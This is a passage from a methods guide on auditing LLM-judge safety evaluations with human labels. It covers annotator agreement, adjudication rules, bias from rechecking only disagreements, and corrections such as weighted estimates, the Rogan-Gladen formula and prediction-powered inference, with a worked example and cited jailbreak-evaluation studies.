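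James reports two broader criticisms. Wong and colleagues (2021) consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and propose comparing agreement with the level reached when the annotation is repeated. Klie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 591 language datasets and found that many papers reported a kappa without considering sample size, skewed labels or the annotators' expertise.

How much agreement researchers need depends on how they will use the labels. A kappa of 0.75 may be fine for an audit in which an adjudicator decides every uncertain and disputed item. The same kappa would be worrying if only one of the two annotators had labeled each response, because nobody would have found the disagreements.

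### What agreement figures can hide

A group short of time might give the second annotator only the responses that the first marked uncertain. This can help decide how to label those responses, but it doesn't measure agreement.

In the running example, annotator B would see 20 responses instead of 400 and would mark 6 of them uncertain. Agreement on the 20 would be 30%, and kappa would be exactly 0 because all 20 of A's labels are the same. Neither figure describes the other 380 responses, and the group couldn't assume that B would have agreed with A on those. The group would have missed the 14 responses among them on which B actually gave the opposite label, and B was uncertain about 26 more.

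A random overlap set is a better use of annotators' time. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, one expert labelled 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of these, drawn at random within groups, without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The two experts agreed on 77.5% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.58. Because the selection didn't depend on the first expert's doubts, these figures estimate agreement for all 320 responses.

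Even a well-measured kappa is evidence only that annotators are consistent, and they can agree on a wrong label. Suppose both annotators overlook the rule on fiction and label ten judge-negatives "not harmful", although each contains a complete phishing email inside a story. All ten count as agreement, so kappa doesn't reveal the mistake and the adjudicator never sees the responses. If each has a design weight of 16, the mistake lowers the estimate for the full run by 160 harmful responses, or four percentage points. Controls with known answers might catch it, but only if some of them are stories.

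Disagreements that mostly run in one direction can also escape notice. Take the first sample with 91% agreement and suppose that all 36 disagreements were responses that only B called harmful:

| | Balanced disagreements | One-sided disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators: harmful | 140 | 140 |
| Only A: harmful | 20 | 0 |
| Only B: harmful | 16 | 36 |
| Both: not harmful | 224 | 224 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.81 |
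| Harmful according to A | 40% | 35% |
| Harmful according to B | 39% | 44% |

Kappa is the same to two decimal places, but the shares of responses that the two annotators label harmful now differ by nine percentage points instead of one. The responses would look considerably more dangerous with B as the only annotator than with A.

Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta made a related argument in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), about data that people label to train and test machine-learning systems. These systems can tolerate a lot of disagreement between annotators if it looks like random noise. But if the disagreement follows a pattern, a system can learn the pattern, which inflates its test scores, and this can happen even when kappa is 0.8.

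The same could happen when an audit tests a judge. If the annotators and the judge all treat a disclaimer as a refusal, the annotators will agree with each other and with the judge, and the judge's measured recall will be too high.

The research group can check whether one annotator was stricter by comparing the two cells of its table that count disagreements. Of the 14 disputed items, A called 8 harmful and B called the other 6 harmful, so neither annotator was clearly stricter. After unblinding, the group can repeat the comparison for each condition, using the same saved labels. If A was stricter than B on responses without the system prompt and more lenient on responses with it, the annotators may have judged the two conditions by different standards, even though neither was clearly stricter overall.

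## Resolving uncertain and disputed items

After measuring its annotators' agreement, the research group needs one final label for each of the 400 responses. The annotators agreed on a definite label for 340 of them, calling 130 harmful and 210 not harmful. Of the remaining 60, 14 are disputed, and at least one annotator marked the other 46 uncertain. The harmful share of the sample would be 32.5% if all 60 turned out harmless and 47.5% if all 60 turned out harmful. Because the rule for settling such responses can affect the result this much, the group chose it before anyone labelled a response.

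### Five rules for open items

| Rule | What the people deciding see | Readings needed | Bias it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| B decides A's uncertain items | The responses A marked uncertain | 20 | Nobody reviews A's confident mistakes |
| A and B discuss | Each other's labels and reasons | 120 | The more senior or more stubborn person tends to win |
| A blinded third person decides | The request and the response | 60 | One person's standard settles every hard case |
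| A majority of three decides | The request and the response | 60 | Two people with the same blind spot outvote the third |
| The item stays unresolved | | 0 | None, but the result is a range |

Under every rule, the people deciding stay blind to the model, the condition and the judge's label.

Asking B to decide only A's uncertain items takes little work. In the running example, B reads 20 responses instead of 400, calls 8 harmful and 6 not harmful, and can't decide the other 6. With the 150 that A had already called harmful, the total is 158 harmful responses, or 39.5% of the sample, and 6 remain undecided.

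That is close to the 40% that a full adjudication finds, but partly by luck. A gave a definite label to 40 responses that B would have labeled differently, and under this rule nobody reviews them. A called 20 of these harmful and 20 not harmful. Suppose a careful third reader would reverse A on eight of each. The number labeled harmful wouldn't change, but 16 labels would be wrong, and the errors might not cancel after weighting. If all eight responses wrongly labeled harmful were judge-positives and four of the eight wrongly labeled not harmful were judge-negatives, the estimate for the full run would be too low by 48 harmful responses, or 1.2 percentage points. The rule is better suited to getting a specialist's opinion on responses that A lacked the knowledge to judge.

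Discussion is good at catching oversights. If one annotator missed the last paragraph of a long response, the other can point to it, and the first will probably change the label at once. Discussion works less well when the guide is unclear, because the outcome then depends on who argues longer, and a new annotator may give in to a colleague who helped write the guide. Two annotators can also settle a case by inventing a rule that they then don't apply to the responses they have already labeled. Annotators can reduce both problems by each writing down a reason that cites the guide before they meet.

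Having a blinded third person, the adjudicator, settle disputed items avoids the pressure annotators can feel when they discuss a disagreement. The adjudicator shouldn't see the annotators' labels before deciding, for the same reason that the annotators didn't see each other's. The person with the key file can still use the annotators' written reasons for uncertainty to decide which responses to send to a specialist.

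The weakness of this rule is that one person decides every hard case. The group's adjudicator calls 30 of the 60 open items harmful, which brings the total to 160 of 400, or 40%. A stricter adjudicator who called 45 of them harmful would have brought the total to almost 44%. Having a second adjudicator independently decide some of the same items would show how much the results depend on who adjudicates.

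When two annotators label every item and a third labels only the open ones, a majority vote often gives the same result as letting the third person decide. On the 14 disputed items, a definite third label always matches one of the first two, so it settles the vote. On the 40 items with one definite and one uncertain label, a definite label wins a majority only if the third person repeats it. On the 6 items that both annotators marked uncertain, the majority is "uncertain" whatever label the third person gives.

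Ties also become more common as the number of labels grows. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents notice risks and act on them, had three people label each of 243 items. The 84 items with two possible labels, safe and unsafe, all had a majority, but 11 of the 159 items with four or six possible labels received three different answers. Majority voting therefore needs a further rule for ties.

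### Bounds for unresolved items

Leaving an item unresolved costs nothing and is sometimes the right decision, for instance when the text is unreadable. The result is then a range. If annotators agree that H of n responses are harmful and U remain unresolved, the harmful share of the sample lies between

$$\frac{H}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H+U}{n}$$

Before adjudication, H is 130 and U is 60, which gives the 32.5% and 47.5% above. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, suggests a similar calculation in its statistical guidance for tests that can return an equivocal result. The manufacturer can report performance twice, counting equivocal results once as positive and once as negative. According to the guidance, discarding them would probably bias the estimates.

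For the full run, an unresolved item's effect on the range depends on its design weight. An unresolved judge-positive represents 4 of the 4,000 responses and widens the range by 0.1 percentage points, while an unresolved judge-negative represents 16 and widens it by 0.4. If the adjudicator has time for only some of the unresolved items, the person with the key file should send the judge-negatives first, without telling the adjudicator why.

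The effect on a single condition can be much larger. Ten unresolved judge-negatives from the condition with the system prompt would represent 160 of its 2,000 responses and widen its range by eight percentage points, twice the 4% harmful rate that the judge reported there. This could make it impossible to tell how well the prompt works, which is the best argument for paying an adjudicator.

These bounds show only how much the missing decisions could change the result. They aren't a confidence interval, because the sample may still be unrepresentative by chance. The annotators may also have agreed on wrong labels, which the bounds don't account for.

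### What happens when disputed items disappear

Some researchers avoid the problem by analysing only the responses on which annotators agreed. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) includes figures showing how this affects a result. The study tested three language models for harms to disabled people, such as pity, stereotypes or advice that is dangerous given the user's disability. Two of four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled each of 525 prompt-response pairs as harmful or safe, without knowing which model wrote the response.

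The annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 pairs (27%). Of the 382 pairs on which they agreed, they labeled 17.5% harmful. A fifth person, also blinded to the model, then decided the disputed pairs and labeled 57 (40%) harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall harmful rate to 23.6%.

The published counts also allow the rate to be worked out under other rules:

| Treatment of the 143 disputed pairs | Harmful rate |
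|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 12.8% |
| Drop them | 17.5% |
| Let the fifth person decide | 23.6% |
| Count each as half harmful | 26.4% |
| Count all as harmful | 40.0% |

Adjudication raised the harm rate for each model by about six points, from 25.8% to 32.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 17.1% to 22.9% for Grok-3 and from 10.1% to 16.0% for Phi-4. The models' order stayed the same, but the gap between prompt categories narrowed. Among the agreed pairs, prompts about vision produced harm 38.2% of the time and prompts about neurodiversity and learning 12.8%, a ratio of about three to one. After adjudication, the rates were 37.3% and 17.5%, or about two to one. *DisaBench* still describes the vision rate in its conclusion as nearly triple the rate for neurodiversity and learning, which is true only if the disputed pairs are left out.

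Even 23.6% may be too low. The fifth person had experience in red teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) but no lived experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the type of harm. They also list relying on a single adjudicator as a limitation.

Items can also be excluded because the language-model judges disagree. Shang and colleagues compared the human labels with the majority verdict of five such judges and found that they matched on 76.5% of 226 items. They left out another 17 items on which the judges had no majority. Counting those as failures to match the human label would lower the figure to about 71%.

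### Rechecking only the judge's disagreements

If, after unblinding, a group rechecks only the human labels that contradict the judge's, the judge's measured agreement with people can only rise. Some of those labels will be human mistakes that shouldn't count against the judge. But each label a reviewer reverses turns a disagreement into an agreement, and nobody reviews the responses on which the judge and people already agree, so none of those can become disagreements.

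Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 2001) describes it as a widely used way to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for infections. Researchers compared a new test with an older, imperfect one and used a third test to settle only the cases where the two disagreed. Critics had attacked the method in several leading journals by the time Hadgu (2000) published the editorial *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*.

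The FDA guidance has a worked example with 220 patients. The last column shows how many really have the condition. A researcher who retests only the disagreements would not know this number for the first and last rows.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

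The tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, used only on the nine disagreements, shows that the new test was right in eight of them. If the researcher replaces the older test's result in those eight cases, agreement rises to 219, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test is right about only 212 patients, or 96.4%.

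The distortion is larger for recall. In the revised table, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 97.8%. It actually finds 44 of 51, or 86.3%, because six of its misses are in the last row, where the older test missed them too.

The third test can raise agreement even if it is inaccurate. As the FDA guidance points out, settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise it. In this example, a coin toss would change about half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour, giving an average agreement of 98%.

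Medical researchers still differ in how they handle results on which two tests disagree. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports improved agreement on positive results after further testing of only the 62 results on which the tests differed, although 34 of those remained unresolved. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not change any results because the third test had its own errors and they had used it only on the disagreements.

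#### FAR.AI's validation of its judge

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI rechecked only disagreements, but they published the figures from before and after the recheck. Five team members had divided up the labelling of 600 responses. The team used second labels on 20% of the responses only to measure agreement (kappa 0.80).

The judge and the original human annotators disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled all 84 again without knowing either label. They saw only the request and the response. The reviewers reversed the human label on 16 of the 74 responses that only the original annotators had called harmful, and on 2 of the 10 that only the judge had called harmful.

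| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people agree | 516 of 600 (86.0%) | 534 of 600 (89.0%) |
| Harmful responses the judge missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Harmless responses the judge flagged | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

Blinding the reviewers to which label came from the judge kept them from favouring it. Part of the improvement still comes from the review procedure, because nobody relabelled the other 516 responses. A kappa of 0.80 means two annotators disagreed on roughly one response in ten, so the single labels must contain some mistakes, and some of those will match the judge's labels by chance. If a review had reversed 18 of the 516 labels (3.5%), agreement would have returned to 86%.

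The share of missed cases has the same problem. The judge and the first annotators both called 330 responses harmless. If 10 of those were harmful, the judge would have missed 68 of 256 harmful responses, or 26.6% instead of 23.6%.

The review had its most visible effect on GPT-5.5. The first annotators had called 5 of its 100 responses harmful, while the judge had called all 5 harmless. The reviewers changed all 5 labels to harmless, which brought the model's count of harmful responses to zero. They may well have been right, but nobody reviewed the 93 responses that the judge and the first annotators had both called harmless, where a review could only have raised the count.

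#### Adding a random share of agreed items

The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements as well. According to the FDA guidance, this is necessary for an unbiased estimate, provided the final check is a reference standard (the best available method of finding the truth).

Timm and colleagues could have drawn 100 of the 516 agreed responses at random and mixed them with the 84 disagreements. Each sampled response would have represented about five agreed ones, so if the reviewers had reversed 3 of the 100 labels, about 15 of the 516 would probably have been wrong. Agreement would then have been about 519 of 600, or 86.5%, and the review would have shown that human mistakes hid nearly as many of the judge's real errors as the apparent errors they created.

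A second human reading isn't a perfect reference standard, because reviewers from the same team, using the same guide, may repeat the first annotators' misunderstandings. An auditor can get closer to the truth by using two reviewers for each response, or an expert where the topic requires one.

The research group's own adjudication avoids the worst of this bias because the group chose the 60 open items by comparing its annotators' labels with each other, not with the judge's. An adjudicator's decision can therefore move a human label away from the judge's as easily as towards it. But the 340 agreed labels may still include mistakes that both annotators made.

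The group can estimate how many agreed labels are wrong by adding 40 random agreed items to the adjudicator's file, making 100 rows. Mixing the items also stops the adjudicator from assuming that every row is contested, as in *Beyond Belief*. If the adjudicator rejected 2 of the 40 agreed labels, about 17 of the 340 would probably be wrong. The group should report this as an estimated error rate, because correcting only the two rejected labels would leave about 15 other errors in place.

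### Adjudicators who see the machine's reasons

An adjudicator can also see everything instead of working blind. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* for hallucinations, meaning statements in a news summary that the article doesn't support. They used two existing human-labelled datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each summary, gave a verdict with a reason, and quoted any unsupported passage.

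When the two models and the dataset's label didn't all agree, two of the study's authors adjudicated the summary. QAGS-C had 41 such conflicts and SummEval had 242, of which the adjudicators reviewed the first 100. They decided independently at first, but each could see the dataset's label, the reasons both models gave and the passages they copied. The adjudicators used their own definitions of hallucination instead of a shared guide.

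Where both models contradicted the dataset, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. After adjudication, GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller and depend on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have turned out like the first 100.

Atasoy and colleagues suggest that the models caught subtle errors that the original annotators had overlooked. This is plausible, because an annotator can easily miss one invented detail in a summary, and a copied passage shows where to look. But a fluent explanation can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasons and passages can influence adjudicators, and their design can't distinguish labels that were corrected from labels that adjudicators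 were wrongly persuaded to change. They also left the labels unchanged where both models agreed with the dataset, so the share of summaries with three matching labels could only rise.

The tie-breaking rule gave the models even more influence. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after a discussion, the final label was decided by a majority of five labels: the dataset's, the two models' and the two adjudicators'. The adjudicators' labels cancelled each other out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label became the final one. A model's labels shouldn't help decide the answers used to measure its accuracy.

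For comparison, the blind reviewers in Timm and colleagues' study sided with the judge on only 18 of 84 disagreements, or 21%. The two studies differ in their tasks, their models and probably the quality of their first labels, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of showing reasons. An experiment could measure that effect by showing the machine's reasons for only a random half of the disputed items.

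Splitting the decision into two stages gives an auditor some of the benefit of both blind adjudication and adjudication with the machine's reasons in view. The adjudicator first labels every open item blind and saves the file. The adjudicator then reads the machine's reasons and records any change in a new column with an explanation. The blind label remains the main result, and the number of changes shows how much the reasons mattered. If the audit is meant to test the judge model, the reasons should at least come from a different model.

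### Storing final labels apart from individual ones

An adjudicator's decision shouldn't overwrite the annotators' labels. Shang and colleagues had three annotators label each item without seeing the judges' labels, and reviewers then assigned final labels to the cases that remained unresolved. The final labels went into a separate record and the individual labels stayed unchanged, so the agreement between annotators, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.742, describes the original labels.

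The research group can do this with one row per response. In these three rows, the first two responses are the phishing email and the half-finished keylogger from the annotators' files:

| Identifier | A | B | Adjudicator | Final label | How decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQZFDN | Harmful | Harmful | | Harmful | Agreed |
| TKWBRM | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Disputed |
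| VLCGPS | Uncertain | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Uncertain |

Another researcher can use this file to apply a different rule to the same labels or to check whether the adjudicator nearly always sided with one annotator, neither of which would be possible with only the final column.

The record should also include items that never received a final label. Shang and colleagues dropped 8 of 251 items and explained why. Four came from scenarios with no clear user request, so no label could have been right, and they removed those scenarios from the benchmark. The other four had more than one defensible label. Dropping those is harder to justify, because they were real examples of the behaviour under study and among the hardest to classify. Dropping only four has little effect on the results, but the same policy would have a large effect in a study like *DisaBench*.

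### Whether to settle disagreements at all

Some researchers object to assigning a final label at all. Atasoy and colleagues cite Plank (2022), who argues that differences between annotators often reflect natural variation that researchers should model instead of suppressing. *DisaBench* offers some evidence for this view. With the same instructions, its annotators mostly agreed about physical harm and stereotyping but agreed about pity hardly more often than chance (kappa 0.09). Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people disagree about what counts as pity, and that clearer guidelines wouldn't remove the disagreement. If so, an adjudicator who assigns a final label is only choosing one side of that disagreement.

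Calculating a benchmark rate requires a rule for what each response adds to the total, even if disputed items aren't adjudicated. Dropping a disputed item is one such rule, and counting it as half harmful, which gives 26.4% for *DisaBench*, is another. The original labels in Atasoy and colleagues' two datasets also came from different rules. A SummEval summary counted as free of hallucinations only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency, while in QAGS-C two of three experts were enough for each sentence. Neither rule is wrong, but the two hallucination rates aren't directly comparable.

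How informative a disagreement is also depends on its cause. If one annotator missed the second half of a response, an adjudicator should correct the mistaken label rather than keep both. If the annotators understood the response the same way and still disagree about whether it is harmful, their disagreement may be the most informative result available. For each open item, the adjudicator can briefly note whether the cause was an oversight, a difference in judgment, or a missing rule in the guide.

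The questions in the running example's guide are largely factual, so most disagreements should have a correct answer. The group can use the adjudicated 40% as its sample result and publish the earlier range of 32.5% to 47.5% beside it, along with the separate labels. For hate or harassment, the spread of opinion matters more, so the rule also has to reflect whose judgement should count. If one affected annotator's objection is enough to count a response as harmful, the rate for *DisaBench* is 40.0%.

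## Correcting benchmark rates with the human labels

Once the research group has a final human label for each of its 400 responses, it saves a read-only copy of the labels and then unblinds the responses. It saves the copy first because a label changed after someone has seen the condition is no longer blind. If the group later finds a clerical error, such as two labels in swapped rows, it can publish the corrected result next to the original.

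The person with the key file then joins the labels to it by identifier and checks that every identifier matches exactly once and that the design weights add up to the size of the run. Here 200 × 4 + 200 × 16 = 4,000. The weights add up to exactly 2,000 in each condition because the random draw happened to split in proportion. If these totals were slightly off, the group would recalculate the weights within each condition, for example by dividing the 720 judge-positives without the system prompt by the number of them that were audited.

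### Rates by condition

| | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-positives in the run | 720 | 80 |
| Audited, of which harmful | 180, of which 140 | 20, of which 10 |
| Judge-negatives in the run | 1,280 | 1,920 |
| Audited, of which harmful | 80, of which 2 | 120, of which 8 |
| Estimated harmful responses | 560 + 32 = 592 | 40 + 128 = 168 |
| Rate according to people | 29.6% | 8.4% |
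| Rate according to the judge | 36% | 4% |
| Judge's precision | 78% | 50% |
| Judge's recall | 95% | 24% |

The judge made both errors that the group suspected at the start. Without the prompt, it flagged many responses that people found harmless. With the prompt, it passed an estimated 128 harmful responses and flagged only 40. The prompt still reduces harmful compliance, but to slightly more than a quarter of its earlier level, not to a ninth.

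Write r for the judge's rate in a condition, a for the share of audited judge-positives that people call harmful, and b for the same share among judge-negatives. The weighted estimate is then

$$\hat{\theta} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

which gives 0.36 × 0.778 + 0.64 × 0.025 = 29.6% without the prompt and 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.067 = 8.4% with it. With n<sub>+</sub> audited judge-positives and n<sub>−</sub> audited judge-negatives, the standard error (SE, the typical sampling error) follows from

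$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = r^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_+} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_-}$$

The standard errors of the two rates are 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points. The prompt's effect is the difference between the rates, 21.2 points, with a standard error of √(1.6² + 2.2²), or 2.7 points. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 15.8 to 26.6 points, and the judge's estimate of 32 points is well outside it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from eight responses in the condition with the prompt that the judge labelled harmless and the human annotators labelled harmful. Each adds 0.8 points to that condition's rate, so together they account for 6.4 of the 8.4 points. The interval is also too narrow if responses to the same request resemble each other.

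The weighted estimate needs a random sample within each stratum, the true size of each stratum, and correct final labels. It needs no assumption about the judge, so a judge that labelled responses by coin toss would widen the interval but wouldn't bias the estimate.

### Multiplying by precision

The quickest correction multiplies the judge's rate by its precision. This keeps the first term of the weighted estimate, r × a, and drops the second. The result is 28.0% without the prompt, which is close to the weighted estimate, and 2.0% with the prompt, which is less than a quarter of the weighted estimate.

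The shortcut works when the judge misses almost no harmful responses. When the judge misses more of them under the defence, the shortcut makes the estimated effect less accurate. By this method, the prompt cuts harmful compliance to a fourteenth of its level without the prompt, a larger reduction than the uncorrected estimate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used this correction, also addresses a problem in jailbreak studies, where researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts on a request. If the judge's precision is 22% and its mistakes are independent, a single flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, while a set of ten has a 92% chance of containing at least one. Mistakes on the same request probably aren't independent, so the chance for ten is probably lower than 92%. Still, collecting several flagged responses per request,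 as the paper recommends, is better than stopping at the first.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Another correction works backwards from the judge's error rates. It uses recall, which epidemiologists call sensitivity (Se), and specificity (Sp), the share of harmless responses that the judge labels harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. If the true harmful rate is θ, the judge flags a share Se of the harmful responses and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones:

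$$r = \mathrm{Se}\,\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{r + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Over the whole run, the judge caught an estimated 600 of 760 harmful responses (Se = 0.789) and passed 3,040 of 3,240 harmless ones (Sp = 0.938). It flagged 20% of all responses, so the formula gives a corrected rate of 0.138 / 0.728, or 19.0%. This equals the weighted estimate exactly because both use the same weighted counts.

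With the unweighted recall (150 of 160) and specificity (190 of 240), the formula would return a harmful rate of −1.1%.

If the group already has human labels from the run it wants to correct, the formula adds nothing. It is useful when researchers want to measure the judge's recall and specificity once and reuse them on new runs that nobody has labelled. The judge's error rates must be the same in those runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work showing that reuse is valid if the judge's label depends only on whether the response is truly positive, and not, for example, on which model wrote it.

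The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. The formula divides by J, so a poor judge magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.2, an error of one point in the judge's rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that found the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

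### One correction for two conditions

Suppose the group takes the recall and specificity of the whole run and applies them to each condition separately.

| Method | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 36.0% | 4.0% | 32.0 points |
| Precision, by condition | 28.0% | 2.0% | 26.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | 41.0% | −3.0% | 44.0 points |
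| Rogan-Gladen, error rates by condition | 29.6% | 8.4% | 21.2 points |
| Weighted human labels | 29.6% | 8.4% | 21.2 points |

The pooled correction moves both rates away from the human estimates and more than doubles the effect. The judge's recall was 79% across the run, but it caught 95% of the harmful responses in one condition and 24% in the other, so the pooled figure is wrong for both. The two wrong rates still average 19.0%, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal the errors.

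The arithmetic also shows why a shared correction can't reveal that a judge has exaggerated an effect. When both conditions use the same Se and Sp, subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves

$$\hat{\theta}_1 - \hat{\theta}_2 = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{J}$$

For any imperfect judge that is better than chance, J lies between 0 and 1, so the corrected difference has the same sign as the judge's difference but a larger magnitude. If the judge's difference has the wrong sign, the correction enlarges the error.

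Fiedler found such a case in grading exam answers rather than in safety. Two judges marked the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to maths and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's in maths, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. In biology, a shared correction gave a difference in accuracy that was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was less accurate than no correction when the gap between the two values of J was large enough.

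In the running example, J is 0.83 without the prompt and 0.22 with it. A defence is likely to cause such a gap because it is meant to change how models answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test judges on defended models, but it suggests that one defence, Circuit Breakers, may degrade judges further because it trains models to produce garbled text when they meet unsafe content.

The negative rate at least signaled a problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen formula to estimate how often different reviews of a scientific paper overlapped, and replaced any negative result with zero. This common convention does little harm when the true rate is near zero and the estimate falls below zero by chance. Here, though, it would change −3% to 0%, which would imply that the system prompt had eliminated harmful compliance.

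Pooling does more harm to some quantities than to others. If the group pooled a and b instead, it would use 75% for judge-positives and 5% for judge-negatives in both conditions and get 30.2% and 7.8%, an effect of 22.4 points. In these invented data, those two shares differed less between the conditions than recall did, but this method would also fail if the judge's precision fell sharply under a defence. The group knows which quantities were stable only because it labelled responses from both conditions.

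### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a judge's labels on a much larger set. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky sample. In Fiedler's notation for the later version, PPI++,

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

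Ȳ is the harmful rate in the labelled sample according to the human labels, and the two terms in brackets are the judge's harmful rates on all responses and on the labelled ones. λ sets how much weight the judge's ratings get. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is the original PPI estimate.

Suppose the group had drawn 200 responses at random from the condition without the prompt, and the sample happened to include 80 that the judge had labeled harmful, instead of the expected 72. Human annotators label 62 of those 80 harmful and 3 of the other 120, so Ȳ is 32.5%. The judge's rate is 40% in the sample and 36% in the full condition, which suggests that the sample has too high a share of harmful responses. With λ = 1, the estimate is 32.5 − 4 = 28.5%.

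PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For yes-or-no labels and a large unlabelled set, the best λ is close to the difference between the two shares that people call harmful, here 0.775 − 0.025 = 0.75. The estimate is then 32.5 − 0.75 × 4 = 29.5%. The weighted formula gives the same figure, 0.36 × 0.775 + 0.64 × 0.025. So for a judge that returns 1 or 0, PPI++ and weighting the human labels by the judge's totals give nearly the same estimate. PPI becomes more useful when the judge returns a score from 0 to 1, because the score contains more information than two strata can use.

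If the judge is useless, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels, so PPI++ doesn't become unstable as the Rogan-Gladen formula does. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference close to 95% of the time at every level of judge quality. However, PPI++ generally needs separate human labels for each model or condition.

PPI also depends on how the researchers chose the labelled responses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most applications to AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme that is fixed in advance or independent of the human labels already collected. An auditor who uses the first 100 labels to decide which kind of response to sample next needs one of the newer extensions for adaptive sampling.

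Recent guidance is to report a corrected rate with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and a way of dividing the human labels that shortens it. Fiedler also wants J reported for each model, with an interval, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. A shared correction cannot be justified if the interval for the difference in J between models excludes zero, and it may still be wrong if the interval includes zero, because a small audit can easily miss a real difference.

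### The audits in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*

In October 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* applied these corrections in a study of whether two models trained on the same kind of data are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The study used small models from 25 data recipes (collections of training text), with three separate pretraining runs per recipe. Each pretrained model went through the same safety training in two separate runs, which made 150 models. The judge, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not, so the study's rate is the share of non-refusals, including harmless answers. Below, "positive" means "not a refusal".

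#### The first audit

The first audit covered 1,200 responses from 15 models. Twelve of the models were versions of the study's own, and three were OLMo 2 models from the research institute Ai2. The researchers stratified the responses by model, by prompt collection (there were seven), by whether a second judge (Qwen3Guard) agreed with WildGuard, and by whether the response showed signs of being hard to judge, such as opening with a refusal phrase and then continuing.

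Two of the study's authors each labelled every response independently, without knowing which model wrote it or how the judge had labelled it. They classified each response as refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance or incoherent text. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.766 for refusal versus the other three classes combined and 0.673 for all four classes. They settled 227 disagreements together before anyone compared the human labels with the judge's.

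Blinding the annotators to which model wrote each response probably worked, because most of these models differed only in random details of their training and would have been hard to tell apart. But one of the two annotators had also registered the study's predictions, and so had a stake in the result.

The judge's accuracy was 0.880 with design weights (0.758 without), below the researchers' prediction of at least 0.90. They had also predicted a kappa of at least 0.8 between the judge and the human annotators, but it was 0.517. The judge did pass a more lenient rule, which required a weighted accuracy of at least 0.85 overall and at least 0.75 for every model. The lowest weighted accuracy for any model was 0.782. Without weights, six of the 15 models would have fallen below 0.75.

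The judge passed narrowly. For either of two models, changing the one human label with the largest weight would have lowered accuracy below 0.75, and the researchers' rule would then have required a new judge to relabel every response in the study. Changing seven labels would have lowered overall accuracy below 0.85.

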